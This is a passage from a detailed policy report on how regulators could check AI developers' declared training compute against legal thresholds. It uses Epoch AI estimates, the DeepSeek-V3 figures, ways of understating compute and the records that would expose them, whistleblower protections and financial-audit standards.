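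A regulator could also use scores to decide which developers to examine first. It could divide the compute estimated from each model's scores by the compute its developer declared, then start with the highest ratios. This ranking can still be useful if all the estimates are too high by about the same factor. Honest developers with unusually efficient methods would also rank near the top, so a high ranking should not count as evidence against a developer. A developer could lower its ranking by training its model to underperform on the tests, but it would then have to publish worse results or maintain a separate version for customers.

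The example claim would probably not stand out, because its ratio would be only 1.43 times what it should be. The regulator could select it with a simpler rule, asking for records whenever a developer reports between about 7.7e24 and 1e25 FLOP, regardless of the model's scores. Adding the Commission's 30% margin to a figure in that range would put it over the European threshold.

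## Where developers' figures and outside estimates disagree

Few developers publicly declare how much compute they use to train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, nine of them about compute. The average compute score was 26%. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 100% and were the only two to publish the compute used in a final training run. The other 11 averaged 12%, and Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero. Outside estimates of training compute are highest for models from the companies that disclosed the least about it.

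The average score on the 100-item Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the index replaced 55 items and made others stricter. Evidence that doesn't depend on the scoring also points to a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, electricity and emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

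### How Epoch AI builds an estimate

When a developer publishes a figure in FLOP, Epoch AI enters it in its database. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's size and training data, because estimating from hardware usually requires guessing the utilisation. If neither method is possible, it estimates compute from benchmark scores.

Its worked example of a hardware estimate is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of time on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak rate of 1.25e14 FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

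2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.30 = 8.1e21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the top of the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the answer would be 1.35e22.

A developer might also count compute differently from the database. The database counts a multiplication and addition done together as two operations, so a company that counts them as one would report half as much compute. The database also includes the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, but lists fine-tuning, which California's law counts, in a separate column.

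Each entry has one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% range. The last column shows each grade's range for the example claim of 8.4e24 FLOP.

| Grade | Range | Typical basis | Range around 8.4e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | A reported figure, or an estimate that assumes only utilisation | 2.8e24 to 2.5e25 |
| Likely | Within 10 times | Some details missing, such as the number format | 8.4e23 to 8.4e25 |
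| Speculative | Within 31 times | Credible guesses about hardware and training time | 2.7e23 to 2.6e26 |

Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the training time comes from secondhand reports.

Epoch AI grades a figure that the developer reports directly as "Confident", reasoning that there is little room for error. That is reasonable for a research database, but it assumes that the developer is honest. Epoch AI would enter the example claim at 8.4e24 FLOP with its best grade, and the true figure of 1.2e25 FLOP would fall well within the stated range.

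### How many large models have a published figure

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, the European threshold. It marked only one estimate, for Inflection-2, as directly reported. It calculated another seven from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number and inferred from their performance and their developers' resources that they were above the threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above it.

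Epoch AI overrode the same developer's statement about a later model, Inflection-2.5. The developer said the model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e25 FLOP. That would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4e24 FLOP, coincidentally the same figure as in the example claim. Epoch AI instead listed it at 1.0e25, assuming that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it performed better. Better training methods could also explain the improvement. Epoch AI's figure is only 19% higher than the one implied by the developer's statement, but it is on the threshold rather than below it.

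Epoch AI also tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method estimated 1.5e25 FLOP, but the known figure was 7.9e24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to calculate the compute by both methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company's technical report from December 2024 says that the main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million accelerator-hours. The tokens give:

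6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate of about 1e15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, with no time lost, the reported hours would have produced:

2.664e6 × 3,600 × 1e15 ≈ 9.6e24 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of 34%, which is ordinary for a large run.

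DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which double the H800's peak rate. Measured against that higher peak, utilisation was 17%, just below the usual range of 20% to 60%. This is low but believable, because the parts of training that still used more precise numbers ran no faster, and mixture-of-experts models spend a lot of time passing data between chips, which is the H800's main weakness.

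An outsider with only the hours would have been much less certain. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the hours imply 2.9e24 to 4.8e24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 5.8e24 to 9.6e24 using the 8-bit peak. The highest estimate is almost three times the figure from tokens and close to the European threshold.

The two published quantities are therefore consistent, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek reported all its hours. If it had reported its tokens correctly but left out 30% of its hours, the same proportion as in the example claim, true utilisation would have been 24% of the 16-bit peak or 12% of the 8-bit peak. The first figure is within the normal range, and an engineer could probably defend the second.

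### A $6 million run and a $1.6 billion fleet

DeepSeek's report adds 124,000 GPU hours for later stages of training, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.58 million. The figure drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because American companies were spending far more. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, replied that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

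DeepSeek's figure and the outside estimate can both be true, although many readers took the difference as proof that DeepSeek had lied. DeepSeek's figure is the rental value of the chip-hours used to train one model, while the outside estimate is the purchase price of hardware that a company uses for years. A fleet of 50,000 chips could provide the 2.788 million chip-hours used for training in less than two and a half days. DeepSeek's report also states that its figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

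The size of the fleet doesn't confirm DeepSeek's reported hours either. A company with that much hardware could easily have spent more time on the model than it reported, and SemiAnalysis's estimate doesn't cover which jobs the chips ran.

The same gap between the cost of the final run and the total cost of development appears in figures from companies that disclose both. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pretraining run. Data processing took $4 million, the search for good training settings took $2 million, and later training and related experiments took the rest. IBM could honestly report the model's cost as either $2 million or $10 million. Writer, by contrast, spent about $6 million on compute for its model and about $1.5 million on research and development, so no fixed multiplier converts the cost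 of a final run into a total. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users.

### Whether to count the teacher

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticize DeepSeek's published cost for V3 on different grounds. V3 learned partly from the outputs of R1, a DeepSeek model that works through problems step by step before answering, but the published cost did not include training R1. Casper and colleagues call the figure misleading and argue that the true cost was much higher.

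DeepSeek later reported in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that training R1 had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that cost corresponds to 147,000 accelerator-hours, or about 5% of V3's total. The cost is small because R1 started from the base version of V3, whose training had already been paid for.

If the teacher cost about as much as the published R1, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%, much less than Casper and colleagues suggest. The comparison is not exact, because the teacher was an internal version of R1 and DeepSeek has not published that version's cost separately. Neither figure includes the cost of failed experiments, which could be much larger than both.

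Proposed rules differ on whether those experiments should count. Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including abandoned branches and teacher models, except for freely available resources from others and work done purely to reduce risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended in 2024 that developers count only the training that led to the final model, leaving out discarded branches and recomputation. The European Commission's guidelines fall between the two because they include private synthetic data but not a parent model. DeepSeek could therefore report three different totals for V3 from the same records, depending on which rules it followed.

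### Comparing published compute with electricity

AI21 Labs reported 6.00e23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to the 2024 index, and these figures are consistent with each other. Dividing the electricity by the operations gives 3.4 to 4.6 pJ per operation. In the example claim, each operation uses 3.0 pJ at the computing equipment, or 3.6 pJ at the site's meter with a PUE of 1.2, which is within that range.

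This test could also miss a large omission. If AI21's true compute had been 43% higher than reported and its electricity figure correct, each operation would have used 2.4 to 3.2 pJ, which is still plausible for an efficient run. The electricity figure may also not be independent of the compute figure. A meter gives a single reading, so a range as wide as AI21's suggests that the company calculated it, perhaps from accelerator-hours and rated power. In that case, omitting some hours would have lowered the electricity figure too.

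Few open models come with even this much information. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, has had a field for training emissions since 2022, but Wang and colleagues report that it is filled in for fewer than 0.2% of repositories. They sorted popular models into three tiers by how much their developers disclosed. Only first-tier models had enough disclosed to compare several estimates of the same training run. They filled gaps in the second tier with patterns from the first, so any underreporting by the most open developers would carry over into the second-tier estimates.

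### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok

Developers of the largest closed models often publish no compute figure to compare with outside estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train and rated the estimate as low-precision. It grouped the model with others whose compute it had inferred from benchmark scores.

Remarks from OpenAI staff suggest a higher number. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team trained the model across several and aimed for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 implies 2.1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, more than three times the benchmark estimate. He may have meant something looser, such as a tenfold gain in effective compute, which includes better methods as well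 as more hardware.

GPT-4.5 would exceed the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP even if the estimate were five times too high, so the disagreement doesn't affect its status under European law. California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP lies between the two figures, so whether the model exceeds it depends on which figure is right. A regulator in California could not determine that from public information.

GPT-5 shows the risk of estimating compute from a trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the growth in compute of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI instead used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. Epoch AI says that the exact numbers are uncertain but is fairly sure that GPT-4.5 used more compute than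 GPT-5, so outsiders can sometimes rank two models without knowing the compute of either.

xAI's models have much higher estimates. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. It was the first model in the database with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5e26. Epoch AI rates the Grok-3 estimate as high-precision, but it depends partly on what the company chose to say in public. A company that wanted to look powerful could have exaggerated, and one worried about a legal threshold could have said nothing. In this case a large error would not change the legal result, since Grok-3 would still be above the Californian threshold if the estimate were four times too high.

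### Closed models released in 2026

Outside estimates for the newest closed models are informal. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3e27 FLOP for a 2026 model that it identifies as "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That is 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4.

*My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, includes a calculation that shows where a number of this size can come from. It starts with a budget of 1e27 FLOP and assumes that the most efficient model would train on 120 tokens for each active parameter. The short formula then gives about 1.2 trillion active parameters:

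6 × 1.2e12 × (120 × 1.2e12) ≈ 1.0e27 FLOP

The calculation starts from an assumed 1e27 FLOP of training compute and arrives at a parameter count that is plausible for Mythos. This shows that a run of that size would make sense, but not that Anthropic carried one out. If Anthropic had used 60 tokens per parameter on a model of the same size, training would have taken half as much compute.

Epoch AI has recently published more about companies than about individual models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces estimates of the total compute available to five leading developers. None of the ten short analyses in its *Data Insights* from 16 September to 18 November 2026 is about a particular model's training compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears there with a capability score of 166 but no figure in FLOP. Company totals help set an upper limit on a model's training compute,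 but a single released model may account for a small part of the total, as OpenAI's experiments in 2024 show.

### Why the figures differ

The cases above have several causes, and each calls for a different question to the developer.

| Cause | Case | Size of the effect | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | IBM's final pretraining run or the whole project | 5 times, in cost | An itemised list of what the developer counted |
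| Utilisation | DeepSeek-V3's hours at 30% or 50% | 1.7 times | A measured utilisation, or the token count |
| Number format | DeepSeek-V3's hours at the 16-bit or 8-bit peak | 2 times | The training settings |
| Missing data | GPT-4.5 from benchmarks or from a remark about a 10x jump | 3.3 times | Any direct figure from OpenAI |
| Error in the method | DeepSeek-V2 estimated from benchmarks | 4.6 times | The model's size and token count |

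The last row comes from Epoch AI's own test, in which benchmark scores suggested 4.6e24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.0e24.

Each of these effects is larger than the 1.43-fold understatement in the example claim. Outside estimates can therefore expose a developer that reports a tenth of its true compute, but an honest difference in scope or number format can easily hide a 30% omission. Differences in scope are the easiest to remove, because the developer can list what it counted. DeepSeek partly did this by reporting the hours for each stage of V3's training separately and naming the work it left out.

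### Whether anyone has underreported on purpose

None of these disagreements is a confirmed case of deliberate underreporting. The accusation against DeepSeek comes closest, but Casper and colleagues object to what the company chose to count and do not allege that it falsified records. SemiAnalysis's figures are for a different quantity.

The lack of a confirmed case of deliberate underreporting among these disagreements is weak evidence of honesty, because few people could have confirmed one. Proof requires internal records or a witness, and evidence that the developer knew its figure was wrong. In April 2026, regulators still lacked the independent technical checks that Ansari looked for. Most of the published figures also date from before the European Commission could fine developers. A company that published its compute in 2024 may have wanted to look efficient or well equipped, but it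 had less reason to stay under a legal threshold.

Suppose 20 developers report their compute, two of them deliberately understate it, and each false claim has a 5% chance of being discovered. There is then a 90% chance that nobody discovers either one. Even if all 20 claims were false, there would be a 36% chance that nobody discovered any of them. If inspections caught 95% of false claims, two false claims would both go undetected only once in 400 cases, so finding none would be good evidence that developers were reporting honestly.

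## How compute could be underreported and which records would show it

There is no confirmed case of deliberate underreporting, so a verifier has to work out what a developer could gain by reporting a low figure and where in its accounts it could put the compute it left out.

In the example claim, the developer gains exemption from the European duties by leaving out 2.5 million accelerator-hours, but leaving out about 1.4 million would have been enough to bring 1.2e25 FLOP down to 1e25. Developers are most tempted to underreport when a model is just above a threshold, and these models are no longer the most advanced ones. Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months while the European threshold has stayed fixed. A developer at 5e26 FLOP would have to hide 98% of its training compute to get under that threshold, compared with only 17% for a developer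 at 1.2e25.

A company that is raising money may want investors to hear about record training runs, and so have a reason to disclose compute rather than hide it. What it tells investors is useful to a verifier because it was meant for a different audience. If the developer in the example claim told investors that it had trained its model on 10,000 accelerators for five weeks, it would have to explain why it reported only 24 days to the regulator.

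### Honest error, favourable interpretation and fraud

The same figure of 8.4e24 FLOP could come from a mistake, a generous reading of the rules or a lie. An engineer who exports only the jobs marked "completed" could leave out 2.5 million hours without noticing. A developer might know about the hours but believe the rules let it omit them, for example because they were used for a teacher model. In a fraud, the developer knows the hours count and conceals them.

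A verifier can't tell from the reported figure alone whether an understatement came from an honest error, a favourable interpretation or fraud, but other evidence can help. Honest errors should sometimes make the total too high, and the same wrong figure will often appear in the developer's internal accounts. A developer with a favourable interpretation should be willing to write it down and apply it to all its models, including any whose totals it raises. A fraudulent developer probably keeps two sets of figures, because it still needs the true ones to run its business.

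Planning documents may contain the true figures. According to a passage from the AI Act's preamble, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), developers allocate compute before they start training, so they can know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. If managers approved a budget request for 8.3 million accelerator-hours before training and the developer reported 2.5 million fewer, it would have to explain the difference, though the request would not prove that it used all the hours.

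### Six forms of understatement

The table matches six ways of arriving at a low figure with the records that would expose them.

| Form of understatement | Record that would contradict it | Record that would not | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training stage left out | Checkpoints between the last declared stage and the released weights; a provider's hourly bill | Logs of the declared stages | Stored checkpoints and released weights, or the provider's records |
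| Work divided among providers, affiliates or dates | Bills from all providers, grouped by the customer's real owner | A bill from any one provider | Power to obtain records from several companies, perhaps in several countries |
| Training hours booked as research or inference | Job logs, training code and checkpoints; for inference, records of user traffic | Total hours, chip counts and electricity totals | The cluster's complete log and a sample of the code |
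| A low utilisation or peak rate assumed | Token counts and the training software's record of tokens per second | Bills and chip counts | Training settings and run logs |
| Compute assigned to a parent or teacher model | The released model's starting weights; records of generated data | Bills, chip counts and power readings | Checkpoints and data records for both models |
| A site not declared | Chip suppliers' deliveries, leases and electricity accounts | Bills, logs and meters from the declared sites | Records that outside companies hold, and power to inspect |

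A verifier with an independent total of the developer's hours can catch an omission only if the hours are missing from the developer's accounts. If the example developer leaves out the last stage of training, an hourly bill would reveal the gap, but a verifier who relied on the developer's own file would miss it. For comparison, DeepSeek's later stages took about 4% of V3's total hours, so a developer that called the missing 30% a minor finishing stage would need records to support that.

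If the developer instead books the training hours as research, they remain in the total. In the accelerator-hour balance for 50,000 chips, research would rise by 9%, from 27 million hours to 29.5 million. Booking them as inference would raise the inference entry by less than 5%. The cloud provider, the chip inspector and the electricity company could all confirm their totals without noticing the change. To find it, someone would have to read the job logs or, for hours booked as inference, check whether the chips had served enough users.

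A developer could split the work between two cloud providers and report only the 5.83 million accelerator-hours supplied by the first, which could honestly confirm the report. The second would have an accurate bill for another 2.5 million but no reason to think it mattered. If the developer instead used an undeclared site, the cloud providers might know nothing about it. About 1,160 accelerators running there for a quarter would draw an average of 1.7 megawatts, so a landlord, a chip supplier and an electricity company would probably each have some record of the site.

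A developer could underreport compute by understating utilisation while reporting its hours accurately. If it claimed 28% instead of 40%, the full 8.33 million hours would come to 8.4e24 FLOP, and every bill would still match the reported hours. A regulator that receives only a hardware estimate should therefore also ask for the number of tokens.

If a developer attributes computing hours to a parent model, whether those hours count toward the released model's total depends on how the parent was used. If the parent only generated training text, the European rules don't count its training, and there may be no violation. If the released model started from the parent's weights, the parent's training is part of the released model's training history. The two cases would produce the same bills but could be distinguished by the released model's starting weights.

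A complete chain of checkpoints from a random start to the released weights would therefore help with all six forms, because it would show the tokens used regardless of where the chips were or what the developer called the job. Developers create this evidence themselves, though, and guard it more closely than any other. The verifier still needs outside totals to account for compute used to generate training data and to make a forged chain harder to sustain.

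Small misstatements can also add up. A verifier might accept a reported utilisation of 37% as close enough to 40%, and separately dismiss a gap of 0.9 million hours as poor record keeping. Together, these two discrepancies would bring the example model's total just below the European threshold. The verifier should therefore add up all the doubtful amounts before deciding that none of them matters.

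### Work divided to stay below a reporting limit

Banks must report large cash transactions, so money launderers sometimes split one payment into several smaller ones, which is called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, examine the equivalent for training compute. They consider jobs run one after another, jobs run at the same time under different accounts, and training that a customer disguises as other work.

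They suggest that providers flag jobs well below the legal limit, such as any job above 1e24 operations when the limit is 1e26. Providers would also set cutoffs for how fast a job computes and how much data its servers exchange. A job that exceeds all three cutoffs counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. The provider then adds up each customer's possible training jobs over time, including parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data, and refers the customer for inspection if the total is too high.

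The equivalent starting point for the European threshold would be 1e23 FLOP. At the rate in the example claim, 10,000 accelerators reach that in about seven hours, so the omitted ten days of work would be well above it. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising the work would not help much, because a customer can add false activity to a training job but can't remove the computation the job requires.

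The method depends on knowing who the customer is, so providers would have to verify identities. They would also have to send their figures to each other or to a central body, since no single provider could count work done elsewhere. Seferis and Fist consider this more a political problem than a technical one, because providers already collect most of the data. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. That assumption is weaker for a run of 1e25 FLOP, which 10,000 accelerators could complete in 29 days. A regulator would also need ownership records to recognise two affiliates as one customer.

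A larger problem for checking a compute claim is that the method adds up all of a customer's training and doesn't separate it by model. The example developer's 27 million hours of research and other training come to about 3.9e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so an honest developer of that size would trigger an inspection every quarter. For a known developer, the method would mostly confirm that the company trains models, though it could help a regulator find companies that have reported nothing.

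Seferis and Fist reason through each case but do not test the method on providers' records. They acknowledge that it could fail if training is spread over separate jobs that exchange almost no data. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers. By 2025, Baker and colleagues were describing the growing success of decentralised training as a challenge for inspections.

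Splitting a job also doesn't change the developer's obligations under European law, which counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. Regulators could make this rule easier to enforce by asking developers to list every provider, affiliate and site that contributed to a model, so that leaving one out would be a false statement.

### When a low figure is lawful

Some methods produce a more capable model with the same counted compute, so the reported figure can be low and still correct. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of these methods and propose rule changes. The table lists their proposals, with the European version of each threshold where they provide one.

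| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | No single estimate | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Learning from an earlier model | Up to 10 times | Lower the threshold to 1e24 FLOP, or regulate the new model if its teacher was over the threshold |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to 5e24 FLOP, or 2e24 to be cautious |
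| Computing for longer when answering | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Add an equivalent amount to the training total |

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% rule for the now-revoked American executive order, basing it on the scaling results of Hoffmann and colleagues. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more training. European law already counts fine-tuning, although they find it unclear whether it includes very small amounts.

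In the example claim, the omitted work is 43% of the declared total, so it would count under the 15% rule even if the developer called it fine-tuning. But the rule would still allow a developer to train a model with 9e24 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 14%, and leave the fine-tuning out of its report, even though the total would be 1.03e25 FLOP.

Lower thresholds would remove the incentive for some understatements. If the example model had learned from another model and the threshold were 1e24 FLOP, both the true and the false total would be far above it. The developer would then gain more by denying that it had used a teacher model than by understating its compute. Under each of these proposals, the verifier would have another statement to check. The estimated savings are also uncertain, since most of the estimates, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, come from experiments designed for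 other purposes.

A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller model that learned from it. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators look for unreleased models. The hours spent training the teacher would appear in the accelerator-hour balance, probably under research, so a regulator could ask for a list of large internal models along with the totals. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models before developers may train or release them, lists unauthorised internal use first among its five main challenges.

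Extra computation used to answer queries is harder to write into a threshold, because a developer can change the amount after release and different customers may get different amounts. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the cost of each answer to limit how much developers use this computation to get around the rules, but a regulator that wanted to count it would need usage records as well as training records.

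### Independent layers of checking

No single record catches every form of understatement, so the checks have to be combined. Drawing partly on 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues say that the verifier of an agreement between states must confirm four things: that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

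A dishonest developer will look for the weakest of these checks. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of detecting undeclared work at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A developer that knows this will use the hidden site, so the chance of catching it is about 20%. Spending more on checking declared sites would not raise that chance. Baker and colleagues add that this reasoning can miss smaller violations spread across several places at once.

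They therefore propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and some chips would need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
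| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters help estimate total use, and the verifier subtracts confirmed uses | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Employees reveal violations, for instance by giving inconsistent answers | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, with or without cooperation | Others can't easily check the evidence |

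Using several checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of missing a false claim, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If all three rely on the same altered scheduler log, the chance is still 50%. Checks on compute claims can easily share a source in this way, for instance when a developer calculates both its electricity estimate and its FLOP total from the same set of hours.

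Some of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" share weaknesses. Network taps and analogue sensors may both need a small secure cluster to analyse their data, so an attacker who compromised that cluster could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail if the only people who knew about a violation were loyal to the company. A verifier should therefore trace each piece of evidence back to the person or device that first recorded it, and count pieces with the same origin as one.

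Baker and colleagues aim to oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months provide 2.9 million accelerator-hours, so the omission in the example claim is slightly below the smallest violation they aim to detect. They say the technical layers need substantial research before anyone can rely on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so a regulator could start using them much sooner.

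### Whistleblowers, interviews and small teams

Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centres. In the example claim, the engineers who kept the cluster running for ten more days would know about the omitted hours, and the finance staff who handled the bill might too.

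California's law on frontier models, SB 53, forbids developers to punish employees for telling the authorities that the company has broken that law or poses a catastrophic danger, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed missing compute hours would probably have to rely on the state's general labour code, which protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency.

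Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors and suppliers' staff, so it could help a technician who works for a data centre owner rather than the developer. It may be of little use to someone who works for an American company in California. Neither SB 53 nor the directive pays people for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. They suggest similar rewards for AI, paid only for allegations that a verifier can confirm independently, which should discourage false ones.

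Legal protection doesn't help if employees don't realise anything is wrong. The engineers in the example may know exactly how long training lasted without knowing what the company told the regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff use a supervised computer to read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. For a compute claim, one page with the dates and the number of chips and tokens would probably be enough. A researcher who remembers training on 20 trillion tokens would notice if the company had declared 14 trillion.

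Interviews can test the same facts even if no employee comes forward. A verifier could ask several employees separately when training began, how many chips it used and when it ended, then compare their answers with the declaration. To protect those who speak up, Baker and colleagues would have the company regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so its length would not reveal who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, the company and the verifier would agree in advance which questions are allowed.

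Research on tracking compute needs to start early because it takes years, but a regulator checking claims today can use whistleblower protection sooner. *Certified Safe* treats the research as urgent and says the protection can wait until an approval system begins.

The main objection is that a company could confine the secret to a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues accept that this might work. The size of the group depends on which fact the company is hiding. It can't easily hide a ten-day job on 10,000 accelerators from its own engineers, but one or two people could remove the job from a report. If only five people could recognise the report as false, and each had an independent 2% chance of disclosing this, the chance that anyone did would be about 10%. If the company had to show the report to 100 people who knew about the training, the chance would be 87%. Colleagues influence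 each other, so the real figures would differ, but showing the report to more staff should still make the secret harder to keep.

Staff may be able to tell verifiers less as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people follow a training run closely. Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep human managers and data centre staff. A technician could still tell a verifier that the machines were busy for ten days longer than the company reported, but probably not which model they were training.

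## What financial auditing offers and where it falls short

Companies already pay outside auditors every year to give an opinion on whether their accounts are free of serious error. Auditors do this without rechecking every transaction. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The IAASB also writes the International Standards on Assurance Engagements (ISAEs), which cover checks on other kinds of information.

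Auditors divide a figure into assertions, each of which must be true for the figure to be right. For inventory, these include that the goods exist, the company owns them, the list is complete and the values are correct. The four parts of a compute claim must likewise each be true, and the example claim fails on completeness. An auditor would not accept proof that the declared run took place as evidence that the declared hours are complete.

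| Standard | What a financial auditor does | Equivalent for a compute claim |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 320, materiality | Decides how large an error would matter | Works out how many hours would take the model over a threshold |
| ISA 500, evidence | Judges whether records are relevant and reliable | Prefers a provider's bill to a developer's spreadsheet |
| ISA 501, inventory | Attends the stock count | Counts accelerators on site |
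| ISA 505, external confirmation | Writes to banks and customers | Asks the compute provider how many hours it supplied |
| ISA 520, analytical procedures | Compares a figure with what related data would predict | Compares hours with electricity or tokens |
| ISA 530, sampling | Tests some items to judge the rest | Tests a sample of accelerator-hours |
| ISA 240, fraud | Looks for signs of deliberate misstatement | Looks for deleted or relabelled jobs |
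| ISAE 3402, service organisations | Uses another auditor's report on a supplier | Uses a report on a cloud provider's metering |
| ISAE 3000, other assurance | Gives an opinion on a figure outside the accounts | Gives an opinion on the FLOP total |

### How large an error would matter

Under the IAASB's *ISA 320, Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), an error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, alone or together with other errors. Auditors often start from a percentage to set the threshold, and the standard's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. According to the standard, the main users of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, who may use them for decisions that aren't economic. A compute claim is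 closer to this case.

The regulator mainly has to decide whether the model is above 1e25 FLOP. A model reported at 8.4e24 FLOP would need another 1.6e24 to reach the threshold, or about 1.11 million accelerator-hours at the example claim's rate. An omission larger than that is material because it would change the decision. The European Commission's 30% margin is wider than that gap, so an honest estimate can stay within the margin and still contain a material error.

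Auditors also set a lower working limit, called performance materiality, to leave room for errors they don't find and for small ones that add up. The standard gives no fixed percentage, but at three quarters of 1.11 million hours, the limit would be about 830,000 hours. Auditors may treat a smaller error as material because of the circumstances. A developer that deliberately hid 100,000 hours, for example, would give a verifier reason to doubt the rest of its records.

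The developer's ordinary financial audit would probably not catch the omission. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the missing 2.5 million hours cost $5 million. That is about 0.6% of the $876 million it would cost to run 50,000 accelerators for a year at the same price. The accounts might also be correct, because the company spent the same money on computing whether it called the work training or research.

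### Evidence from outside the company

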